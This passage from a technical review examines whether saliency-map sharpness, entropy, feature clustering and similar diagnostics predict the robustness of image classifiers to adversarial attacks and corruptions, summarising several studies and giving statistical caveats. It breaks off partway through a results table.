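Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks made robust by penalising large gradients of the loss during training. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven penalty strengths, and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each network, they measured the alignment of 1,000 images and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation their attacks found.

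On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. Within a single network, however, alignment and robustness had no visible correlation across images, so images with clearer maps were not generally harder to attack. The linearised robustness closely tracked the size of the perturbations, so it does not explain the missing correlation. The dot products of the images with their rescaled gradients were scattered around zero, and the median alignment therefore measured how widely they were scattered. This spread grew with the network's robustness but did not show which individual images were more robust.

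On MNIST, by contrast, alignment and robustness were highly correlated across images, but the median alignment stopped rising once the networks passed a certain level of robustness.

Differences in linearity explain much of this. Alignment with the gradient of the gap made up less than 55% of its bound for the least robust ImageNet network and almost 85% for the most robust one. The more robust networks thus behaved more like the linear classifier, which strengthened the link. On MNIST, the linear part accounted for nearly all of the gap at first, then fell suddenly below half at about the point where the alignment stopped rising. The theory therefore helps explain a trend across networks that differ only in the strength of one kind of training, but it gives little support for calling a prediction robust because its map looks clear.

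### Why the maps become sparse

Adversarial training can also concentrate a gradient map on fewer pixels, which is closer to what saliency entropy measures. The usual attack may change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. Against a linear function with gradient $g$, the most it can change the output is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |g \cdot \delta| = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\|g\|_1$$

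The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but an attack that can change each input value by at most $\epsilon$ can change the output by $7\epsilon$ with the first and $5\epsilon$ with the second. Training against this attack therefore favours gradients concentrated in a few entries. Training against an attack with limited Euclidean length does not, because that attack can change the output equally in both cases.

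*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this for one-layer models. The theorem defines an input's strength as its average agreement with the label. If an input is independent of the others given the class and its strength is below $\epsilon$, an adversarial training step shrinks its weight towards zero on average. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the weight of an input with strength 0.05 shrinks, while the weight of one with strength 0.5 can keep growing. The theorem describes a single training step, not the final weights.

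In one-layer models, inputs with zero weight get zero saliency from Integrated Gradients. Chalasani and colleagues measured how much adversarial training and an $\ell_1$ penalty, a standard way to make weights sparse, each raised the Gini index of the Integrated Gradients maps compared with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Model | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy drop | Gini gain, $\ell_1$ penalty | Accuracy drop |
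|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional network | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Spambase (emails) | One-layer model | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |
| Mushroom | One-layer model | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |

The penalty did about as well as adversarial training in the one-layer models but much worse in the deep networks. So sparse maps in deep networks don't seem to come simply from sparse weights, and the one-layer proof doesn't explain them.

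*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It analyses a procedure closely related to adversarial training, in which the data and the network grow while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink at matched rates. In the limit, training selects a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers have that loss, it selects the one with the smallest sum of the average of $\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$ over the data and a measure of the network's complexity.

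They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several attack budgets and examined existing ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. Even small budgets, which barely affected clean accuracy, lowered the average $\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$ and raised the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold. That share alone is a poor measure of sparsity, because dividing all logits by 10 also raises it without changing any prediction. But Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's scale, also rose with the budget.

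Hoyer sparsity did not rise when Lunk and colleagues trained classifiers against attacks of limited Euclidean length. This agrees with the example of (3, 4) and (5, 0), and it is a serious problem for using sparsity to diagnose robustness. Two robust classifiers can differ in sparsity because they were trained against different kinds of attack.

### Does aligning the gradients make a classifier robust?

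If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might also produce robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested this with a training objective that directly promotes alignment. It reports significant robustness to adversarial attacks on several datasets and architectures, which increased with better alignment. Chalasani and colleagues had earlier proved that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is exactly equivalent to ordinary training with an extra penalty on unstable Integrated Gradients maps.

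In *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021) trained a network first to match the saliency maps of an already trained network, and then to concentrate its loss gradient on the most salient pixels. They report 54.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for standard adversarial training.

Their results table also contains a strong counterexample, JARN-AT1, an earlier method that trains the gradient of the loss to resemble the image. It kept 50.0% accuracy under 5 steps of PGD, 27.6% under 10 steps, 15.5% under 20, and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Most of its apparent robustness was due to weak attacks, so a classifier's gradient can resemble the image even when the classifier has almost no robustness.

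Even when the robustness is real, alignment may not cause it. Etmann and colleagues point out that a natural penalty for poor alignment also shrinks the gradients, and smaller gradients alone can make a network more robust. An experiment would have to hold gradient size constant to separate the two effects.

In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) perturb training images in a direction taken from a saliency map or from a bounding box around the object. They report better robustness, with larger gains from finer maps. This suggests that saliency maps contain information about where attacks will act, but not that a network with clear maps is robust.

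Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute aligned gradients to off-manifold robustness, or robustness to changes that make an image unlike those in the data. If they are right, clear saliency maps would indicate this kind of robustness, not robustness in general.

### Robust versions of CLIP

Bok and colleagues recently studied entropy and the Gini index in larger models, comparing CLIP with two adversarially fine-tuned versions, TeCoA and FARE, each trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At full resolution, the robust versions' maps were only slightly more concentrated than CLIP's, with entropy ratios of 0.986 to 0.990 against 0.991.

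The Gini index separated the models somewhat better. Averaged over the four people for whom the researchers report map statistics, it was 0.234 for CLIP, 0.236 and 0.247 for TeCoA trained at 2/255 and 4/255, and 0.252 and 0.266 for FARE at the same budgets. Within each method, the maps were more concentrated at the higher budget. But FARE trained at 2/255 had more concentrated maps than TeCoA trained at 4/255, so the training method mattered as much as attack strength. The index varied far more between individual images than between the model averages. For one person, it ranged from 0.078 to 0.420 for CLIP and from 0.050 to 0.612 for FARE trained at 4/255.

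When Bok and colleagues pooled the maps to coarser grids, the entropy ratio fell clearly for the robust versions, while CLIP's stayed fairly stable. The robust versions also highlighted different places than CLIP did. On average, fewer than 10% of the pixels in the top 1% of either CLIP's map or a robust version's map were in the top 1% of both.

To make these maps, the researchers trained a decoder to predict an image's feature vector from a brain scan of a person looking at that image. They then covered small patches of the image and measured how much its feature vector moved away from the decoder's prediction. The maps therefore depend on the scans and the decoder as well as on the image model, and they don't explain a classifier's decision. They compared the models on brain decoding and not on accuracy under attack, so the study can't show whether the most concentrated maps belonged to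 the most robust model.

### Maps from different training runs

Saliency maps can also vary with the random seed used in training. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to classify skin lesions. Adversarial training gave sharper gradient maps, with most of the saliency inside the lesion. But networks whose training differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training images, had visibly different maps for the same lesion.

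This evidence consists of a few example images without a similarity score. It is compatible with the finding by Lunk and colleagues that average sparsity hardly varied over five seeds, because an average over a test set can be stable even if the maps of individual images vary. A single pair of heat maps from two networks is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

Stronger adversarial training didn't always make the maps clearer. Margeloiu and colleagues trained networks on adversarial perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and usually got the clearest maps with limits between 3 and 5. At 8 and above, the maps became very noisy. For one image, the map from a network trained with a limit of 1 mostly highlighted hairs on the skin, while maps from networks trained with higher limits highlighted the lesion. Some maps from robust networks highlighted artefacts such as hairs or dark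 regions.

### Activation maps and common corruptions

The proofs don't apply to Score-CAM because they concern the gradient at each pixel. Adversarial training with the usual attack lowers $\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, but it doesn't directly penalise activation that is spread over the cells of a late layer.

Adversarial training could even make Score-CAM maps less concentrated. If a robust network's logits respond less to image changes, masking may produce smaller differences between logit gains, and softmax then spreads the weight more evenly over the activation maps. In the earlier example of the cat on the sofa, halving all logits lowered the face's share of the heat from 94% to 74%. Whether adversarial training has this effect depends on how much it changes the scale of the logits, which one can check by comparing the gains in the robust and standard networks.

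The most direct evidence on activation maps comes from Margeloiu and colleagues, who computed Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer. Only the network trained with a limit of 1.5 highlighted the lesion alone. The other robust networks also highlighted much of the surrounding skin, and the researchers considered their maps generally uninformative. Adversarial training therefore sharpened the gradient maps but did not reliably sharpen the coarser activation maps. This is one small study of one architecture, but it shows that results about gradient maps don't automatically apply to activation maps.

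The theory extends more easily to random noise than to other common corruptions. In the linear example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel changes the prediction with probability $\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)$, the same relation that Ford and colleagues used. With $\sigma = 2$, that probability is 0.7% for classifier A and 13% for classifier B, so A, which has the better-aligned gradient map, is also more robust to noise.

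This fails for a corruption that moves every image in a particular direction. Suppose we subtract 3 from the first pixel and 6 from the second, which leaves (1, −3). Classifier A's score falls from 11 to −1 and its prediction changes, while classifier B's score remains 5. The shift is longer than the distance to either boundary, so the outcome depends on the shift's direction relative to the weights rather than on those distances. Blur, fog and loss of contrast are closer to this case than to random noise. For example, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resists small attacks but was much less accurate than the ordinary network under severe loss of contrast.

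## Testing whether the diagnostics predict robustness across classifiers

A partial theory links clear gradient maps to resistance against small adversarial perturbations, but no comparable theory covers blur, fog or a change of camera. Diagnostics for those changes have to be tested empirically, by computing the diagnostic for many classifiers, measuring their robustness directly, and checking whether the two correlate. Researchers have done parts of this test for saliency maps and for features, but rarely all of it.

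### The test

1. Collect classifiers that differ in robustness, including several with about the same clean accuracy.
2. Compute the diagnostic for each classifier on the same images with the same settings.
3. Measure each classifier's accuracy on altered images.
4. Correlate the two numbers across the classifiers.
5. Remove the effect of clean accuracy from the correlation.
6. Fix every setting of the diagnostic, and repeat the measurement on alterations that played no part in choosing it.

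Clean accuracy needs removing because a more accurate network usually also does better on altered images. Its saliency maps may be sharper too, simply because it is more confident. Partial correlation measures what is left of the link. Let $r_{DR}$ be the correlation between diagnostic and robustness, $r_{DA}$ the one between diagnostic and clean accuracy, and $r_{RA}$ the one between robustness and clean accuracy:

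$$r_{DR\cdot A} = \frac{r_{DR} - r_{DA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}$$

Suppose a diagnostic correlates at 0.8 with robustness and at 0.85 with clean accuracy, while clean accuracy correlates at 0.9 with robustness. The partial correlation between the diagnostic and robustness, controlling for clean accuracy, is then 0.15, so the diagnostic adds almost no information about robustness beyond clean accuracy. The same formula works with prediction consistency in place of clean accuracy.

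Repeating the measurement on new alterations guards against chance correlations. A researcher who tries five saliency methods on four layers has 20 diagnostics to choose from. With 12 classifiers, a diagnostic unrelated to robustness has a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.58 in either direction. If all 20 diagnostics were unrelated to robustness and independent of each other, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a correlation that strong.

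### How many classifiers are enough

A correlation from a handful of classifiers is very uncertain. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ classifiers runs between

$$\tanh\left(\text{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The table gives the interval around a measured correlation of 0.6.

| Classifiers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
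| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With 12 classifiers, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. The confidence interval formula also assumes that the classifiers are independent. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a design, a dataset and often a training recipe, so 12 networks from four families provide less information than 12 unrelated ones, and the true interval is wider.

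### Foreground saliency and foreground noise

If a saliency map shows which region a classifier depends on, classifiers with more saliency on the object should lose more accuracy when noise covers the object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photos in ten classes, in which paid workers had outlined every object. Their main comparison included 17 networks, among them ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets, vision transformers, and CLIP. They froze each network's features and trained a new last layer for the ten classes. All 17 then classified over 90% of the clean test images correctly, which removed most of the differences in clean accuracy.

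They added Gaussian noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, with ten random draws for each image and strength. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A higher value means greater dependence on the object. A network with accuracies of 80% and 60% has an RFS of 0.33. One with 60% and 40% has the same gap but an RFS of 0.2, because a larger gap is possible at its mean accuracy.

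RFS varied widely across networks, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values, far below ordinary ResNets. Networks trained to match images to other views of the same image or to captions also tended to have low RFS. In vision transformers, RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while in ResNets it stayed about the same. A separate test partly supported these results, since adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey.

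The saliency maps showed little of this. Moayeri and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps and scored their overlap with the object's outline in five ways, one of which is the same as object focus. Average overlap was similar across most networks, but CLIP's vision transformers scored consistently lower, and the vision transformers trained on the largest labelled dataset also tended to score low. The adversarially trained ResNets had high overlap, although the noise test showed that they depended more on the background, relative to the object, than any other group. Anyone who picked classifiers by object focus would therefore have overestimated how much these ResNets relied on the object.

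Moayeri and colleagues compared averages in charts and gave no correlation between overlap and RFS, so the strength of the mismatch is unclear. RFS is also an imperfect measure of dependence, because noise in the background can disturb the features the network computes for the object. None of the maps came from Score-CAM.

The maps were more useful for finding suspicious images than for ranking networks. Sorting the photos by how little the saliency favoured the object brought up ships with the water highlighted, and birds with branches and bird feeders highlighted. Noise tests also showed that many networks depended heavily on the background for ships. Overlap varied much more between classes than between networks, so a comparison of classifiers on different sets of photos could easily reflect differences between the photos rather than between the classifiers.

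### When the background contradicts the label

High object focus should help a classifier only if the background is misleading. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) trained many versions of one ResNet-50 design with different augmentations and penalties, and asked whether the versions with more saliency on the object were more accurate. They computed the saliency maps with DeepLiftShap, which compares a network's activations with those for reference images and divides the difference among the pixels. To measure focus, they used each pixel's saliency to predict whether the pixel belongs to the object, and took the area under the precision-recall curve.

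They used three datasets. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes and a test set in which each object appears on a background from another class. Waterbirds places photos of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Caltech Camera Traps has photos of wild animals taken by fixed cameras, some in locations that are not in the training data. The table shows the R² between focus and performance, which is the share of the variation in one that a linear fit on the other explains.

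| Test images | Background | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, original | Fits the label | No positive correlation |
| ImageNet-9, swapped | Fits a different class | 0.4 |
| Waterbirds, matching | Fits the label | 0.004 |
| Waterbirds, flipped | Fits the other class | 0.08 |
| Camera traps, known places | Seen in training | 0.07 |
| Camera traps, new places | Not seen in training | 0.16 |

Focus correlated noticeably with accuracy only on ImageNet-9 images whose backgrounds contradicted the labels. On flipped Waterbirds, where backgrounds also contradicted the labels, the R² was 0.08, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28.

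Individual networks were often far from the trend. On flipped Waterbirds, the ordinary network had a focus score of 48.8 and an accuracy of 76.1%. Strongly penalizing background saliency during training raised focus to 57.7, the highest in the comparison, but accuracy fell to 72.4%. Another network, trained on additional photos in which a generative model had painted over the bird, had a focus of 48.4 and an accuracy of 85.6%. Choosing the penalized network over this one for its higher focus would have lowered accuracy by 13 points on the images where focus should matter most.

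Small objects lower the score, as they do for object focus. In the published comparison, no network scored above 9.7 out of 100 on the camera-trap images, where the animals are small.

### Cues that nobody suspected

The study of focus relied on outlines and on backgrounds that the researchers had chosen to swap. Developers usually don't know which cue to worry about, but a saliency map might still reveal one by highlighting an unexpected part of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dog breeds, after adding either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

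They first confirmed directly that a network had learned the cue. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and the score was the fraction that switched to the class with the cue. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as dependent on the cue, and those scoring below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

They then compared saliency maps by structural similarity. The maps did fairly well on a visible cue that the user already knew about. For the tag, the maps of dependent networks had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.88 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it. On the dog photos, the plain gradient maps of normal networks were slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of dependent networks (0.71), so a map that highlighted the tag was not evidence that the network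 used it. For the blurred background, none of the four saliency methods reliably showed the dependence.

When an image doesn't contain the cue, a user can only notice a problem if the dependent network's map looks different from a normal network's. For the tag, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a failure of the methods. The lower values do not support that well, because their own rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, which means the maps did differ. A better argument is that separately trained networks often have different maps anyway, and a user couldn't tell from a difference on a normal X-ray that a hospital tag was the reason.

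Their user study is easier to interpret. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to say on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps and didn't know about the possible cues gave the dependent network a median of 3 and the normal one a median of 4. Participants who saw only the predictions gave both a 4. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the faulty network. Among participants who had been told about the cues, only those using a method that measures dependence on named concepts rejected it.

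*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all. It proposes a single score for comparing all types of explanation method, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used a different measure for each type, so part of the disagreement may come from the measure. A statistical comparison of maps from many networks can find a difference that a person looking at one map would miss.

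A direct test of robustness is to add the suspected cue to ordinary images and count the changed predictions. This gave clear results for all three cues, including the blur. Saliency maps can suggest cues to test, but a map without odd highlights doesn't rule out such cues.

### Entropy across hundreds of networks

*You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) measures saliency entropy in 450 vision transformers of the same design, which differ in training length (30 to 300 passes through ImageNet), the rule for randomly cropping training images, and the random seed. For each network, it averages the entropy over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for three kinds of map: pixel gradients, Grad-CAM, and layer-wise relevance propagation at the last layer.

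Entropy fell with longer training for all three, so the maps became more concentrated. The cropping rule had no visible effect on entropy, but it did affect accuracy, which ranged from 64.6% to 70.7% among the networks with the shortest training, depending on the rule. Across all 450 networks, low entropy goes with high accuracy, but mostly because longer training produces both. Entropy would not reliably show which of two networks trained for the same length of time is more accurate. Chou repeated the measurement on 72 networks trained with a different optimiser, and entropy again generally fell with training length.

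If a new classifier was trained for longer than an old one, its saliency maps will probably be more concentrated for that reason alone, regardless of any change in robustness. Chou tested accuracy only on ordinary validation images. Running the same 450 networks on corrupted images would be a much better test of whether saliency entropy predicts robustness than any now available, because the sample is large and the architecture is constant.

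The remaining evidence on concentration is weaker. Bok and colleagues compared five CLIP models and found that pooling the maps to coarser grids changed both the Gini index and the entropy more for the robust versions than for the original, but five models are too few to establish a correlation.

Entropy also did poorly at the level of single images in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026). A vision transformer received each image through a series of glimpses, directed either by its attention map or at random. In the attention-guided condition, images with more spread-out (higher-entropy) attention needed slightly more glimpses, but some images with concentrated attention needed many and some with spread-out attention needed only a few. The researchers had expected entropy to predict how much of an image the network needs, but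 concluded that it could not do so reliably.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have correlated the entropy of Score-CAM maps with accuracy on altered images across a set of classifiers. Chou's Grad-CAM measurements are the closest, but they concern clean accuracy.

### Clusters in feature space

Feature-based diagnostics have been tested more completely. In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) tried to predict how well 12 ImageNet networks would classify corrupted images, using only the networks' features for clean images. The networks' clean accuracy ranged from 56.4% (AlexNet) to 81.2% (the small version of the transformer DeiT). They measured robustness as average accuracy over 19 corruptions at five severities, divided by clean accuracy.

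The idea is that a robust network has features in which the images of each class form a compact group, away from other groups. To measure this, the researchers removed the last layer and grouped the feature vectors with a clustering algorithm that never saw the labels. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{\ell}|S_k \cap \ell|$$

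$S_k$ is the set of images in cluster $k$, and $\ell$ runs over the classes. A cluster of seven cats and three foxes contributes 7 to the sum. Computing purity requires labels for the clean images but no corrupted images.

They clustered the images with two algorithms, k-means and multicut. K-means divides the images among a fixed number of cluster centres, while multicut joins or separates images according to their pairwise distances, without a fixed number of clusters. Their best indicator, the product of the two purities divided by clean accuracy, had an R² of 0.87 with robustness.

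As a baseline they used the distances between feature vectors directly:

$$\Delta = (\mu_{intra} + \sigma_{intra}) - (\mu_{inter} + \sigma_{inter})$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances within classes (intra) and between classes (inter). The baseline's R² was only 0.27, possibly because it uses raw distances, which depend on each network's feature scale and number of features (192 to 4,096). The low R² therefore may not mean that class separation is irrelevant.

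Ho and colleagues did not control for clean accuracy. Dividing accuracy under corruption by clean accuracy isn't enough, because the more accurate networks in their data also kept a larger fraction of their accuracy. The accuracies they published are enough to calculate what clean accuracy alone would have predicted and what each indicator adds.

| Predictor of robustness | R² | Correlation after removing clean accuracy | Pairs of networks in the wrong order, of 66 |
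|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.71 | – | 10 |
| K-means clustering accuracy ÷ clean accuracy | 0.83 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Product of purities ÷ clean accuracy | 0.87 | 0.82 | 9 |

The clusters do seem to contain information beyond clean accuracy, but how much is uncertain. With 12 networks, the interval is 0.08 to 0.90 around the 0.65, and 0.42 to 0.95 around the 0.82. Leaving out AlexNet, the least accurate network, lowers the 0.65 to about 0.45. The indicator with the best R² ranked nine pairs of networks in the wrong order, hardly better than clean accuracy, which got ten wrong.

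The researchers also picked the product of purities after comparing it with other combinations on the same networks and corruptions, so its R² is probably a little too high. Their adversarial attacks come closest to a test on new alterations. There the R² fell to 0.66 for DeepFool, which looks for a very small perturbation that changes the prediction, and to 0.44 for the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of fixed size. The interval for the fast gradient sign method corresponds to correlations from about 0.15 to 0.90. The fit was weak when the attack was too mild to affect accuracy and when it was strong enough to defeat every network.

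The 12 networks differ greatly in age, size and architecture, which makes the task easier than choosing between similar classifiers. When Ding and colleagues compared 100 small ResNets that differed only in random seed, neither CKA nor Procrustes distance helped to find the less robust ones.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Prediction stability is a stronger baseline for these diagnostics to beat than clean accuracy. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) introduces effective invariance, a score based on whether a network gives an image and its transformed version the same label and how confident it is in each prediction. Across various models, the score correlated strongly with accuracy, both on test images like the training data and on images from other sources.

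Part of that link could again come from clean accuracy, since better networks are usually both more accurate and more consistent. In the same work, effective invariance also correlated strongly with accuracy when a single model was tested on different shifted datasets. Clean accuracy can't explain this second correlation, because it is constant for a single model. A developer could therefore measure a model's invariance and accuracy on several labelled datasets, fit a line, and use it to estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset. If an invariance of 0.8 went with 75% accuracy and 0.6 with 55%, accuracy on a new dataset with an invariance of 0.7 would probably be near 65%. The estimate would be too high for a shift that makes the model confidently repeat the same mistakes.

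Class separation in the features can provide a similar estimate. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) starts from the lowest error any classifier could reach with a given set of features. An upper bound on this error falls as the distance between the classes grows. The paper compares how well separated the features are on shifted datasets of increasing severity, and reports that accurate models usually have well-separated features.

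Separation and the distance that the features move can give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier has one feature, with class means of −2 and 2, a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and a decision boundary at 0. The table shows three alterations that leave the standard deviation unchanged.

| Alteration | Class means | Average move | Separation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.3% |
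| Pushes the classes apart | −4 and 4 | 2 | 8 | Under 0.01% |
| Pulls them together | −1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 15.9% |
| Adds 3 to every image | 1 and 5 | 3 | 4 | 42% |

Pulling the classes together moves the features half as far as pushing them apart, but it causes far more errors. Class separation correctly predicts which change causes more errors, whereas the distance moved predicts the opposite. Like CKA, however, separation does not detect a shift of all images' features in one direction.

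### A vision transformer fine-tuned on blurred images

Comparing a classifier with a more robust version of itself removes most differences in architecture and training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with ViT-B/16, a base-size vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned six versions, three on images with Gaussian blur and three on images with Gaussian noise, at severity levels 1, 2 and 4. Each version trained on 10,000 altered photos for up to ten passes. The researchers call this adversarial training, but the alterations were ordinary corruptions, not attacks on the network.

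Accuracy on 1,000 new blurred images was 0.649 for the original network and 0.725, 0.744 and 0.753 for the versions trained on increasingly strong blur. The version trained on the strongest blur classified 104 more images correctly than the original, which is clear evidence of an improvement. It classified only nine more correctly than the version trained on the second-strongest blur, so it is doubtful whether the strongest training blur was the best.

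Training on either blur or noise had little or no effect on accuracy for the other, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Clean accuracy therefore can't explain the better results on blurred images, and a useful diagnostic ought to show a difference between the original and the fine-tuned network.

Gao and colleagues first tracked how the prediction develops through the network by applying the final classifier to the class token after each intermediate layer. On strongly altered images, the fine-tuned versions gave the correct class a higher probability from the middle or late layers onwards. They also tended to reach the correct class at an earlier layer, and this effect was larger for blur than for noise.

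They then used sparse autoencoders to compare internal features for clean and blurred images. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary, here 32 times as large as the vector. They trained two types of autoencoder on the second-to-last layer and measured the cosine similarity between the rewritten vectors of each image patch and its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was nearly identical for the original network and the version trained on the strongest blur.

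Accuracy on blurred images rose by ten points with almost no change in this version of feature similarity. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain may not depend on fundamental differences in the learned features. The result also fits a narrower explanation, that fine-tuning changed how the class token collects evidence from the patches or what the last layers do with it. The similarities came from patches, but the classifier uses the class token, and the correct answer appeared earlier there. A cosine for the class token, or the change in the gap between its top two logits, would have tested this explanation directly. The result also depends on how well the autoencoders describe each network, and it covers only one pair of networks and one corruption.

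In the experiment by Benz and colleagues, correcting the batch normalisation statistics raised both feature similarity and accuracy. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can make a network classify correctly even though its features have moved just as far as before.

The entropy results are harder to use. Gao and colleagues computed the entropy of each token's attention weights, averaged it over all tokens and attention heads in a layer, and plotted the difference between clean and altered images. For both blur and noise, the difference was negative in early layers and positive in later ones. This change of sign describes how the network processes altered images differently from clean ones, and it appeared without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the difference smaller for blur. For noise, the original network had a larger difference than the fine-tuned one only around layers 2 to 5, and the gap between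 the two networks mostly closed later.

It is unclear what the sign of the difference means. The researchers interpret the negative difference in early layers as more concentrated attention on altered images. They interpret the original network's high positive difference for blur the same way, although by the first interpretation it should mean less concentrated attention. Their suggestion that fine-tuning helps the network focus on specific patches depends on which interpretation is right.

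Even with the sign settled, the result would be a problem for anyone who reports a single entropy. Blur would change attention in one direction in an early layer and in the opposite direction in a late layer, so an average over all layers could be near zero.

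## Training a classifier to improve its diagnostics

A correlation between a diagnostic and accuracy across classifiers doesn't show that one affects the other. In Chou's 450 networks, longer training led to both more concentrated saliency maps and higher accuracy, so the maps' entropy could track accuracy without affecting it. For a stronger test, researchers can add a diagnostic to the training objective, push it in the supposedly good direction, and measure accuracy on altered images. If the diagnostic measures a cause of robustness, accuracy should rise. If the diagnostic and robustness only share a cause, the diagnostic should improve while accuracy stays the same.

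A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that training on the diagnostic helped, because any method that compares clean with corrupted images also trains the network on corrupted images, which usually helps by itself. A fair control therefore uses the same images and number of training steps but leaves out the diagnostic.

Training can improve a diagnostic score without changing the classifier's behaviour. If the objective penalises the Euclidean distance between the features of clean and altered images, a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features and enlarging its last-layer weights to match, which leaves every logit the same. It can similarly reduce a penalty on the entropy of Score-CAM maps by scaling up its logits, which concentrates the maps without changing any prediction. JARN-AT1 is a real example, since its training pushed the gradients to resemble the image but left it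 with almost no accuracy under AutoAttack.

A diagnostic loses its value as independent evidence of robustness once a classifier has been trained to improve it, even if the training works. If the training objective rewarded stable saliency maps, stable maps afterwards show only that the optimisation succeeded.

### Aligning activation maps with AR2

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, trained ResNets to give corrupted images the same activation maps as clean ones. They used the original form of class activation mapping, which weights each activation map $A_j$ by the last layer's weight for class $c$:

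$$M_c = \sum_j w_{c,j} A_j$$

In a ResNet, this is the last layer's Grad-CAM map multiplied by a constant, before the ReLU removes negative values.

AR2 keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a reference and updates a second copy. For a clean image $x$ and its corrupted version $x'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c \in C}\Big[\text{MSE}\big(M_c(x),\, M_c^{ref}(x)\big) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(M_c(x'),\, M_c^{ref}(x)\big)\Big]$$

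MSE is the mean squared difference between two maps, and $C$ contains the top few predicted classes for either image. The first term keeps the clean map from changing, and the second moves the corrupted map towards it. Matching the two maps within the updated network worked less well, perhaps because the network could then match them by changing its clean maps.

These steps update only the convolutional layers and alternate with ordinary training on clean and corrupted images, because matching maps alone may reduce accuracy. The table shows the mean corruption error, where lower is better.

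| Test set | Original network | Ordinary training steps only | AugMix | AR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
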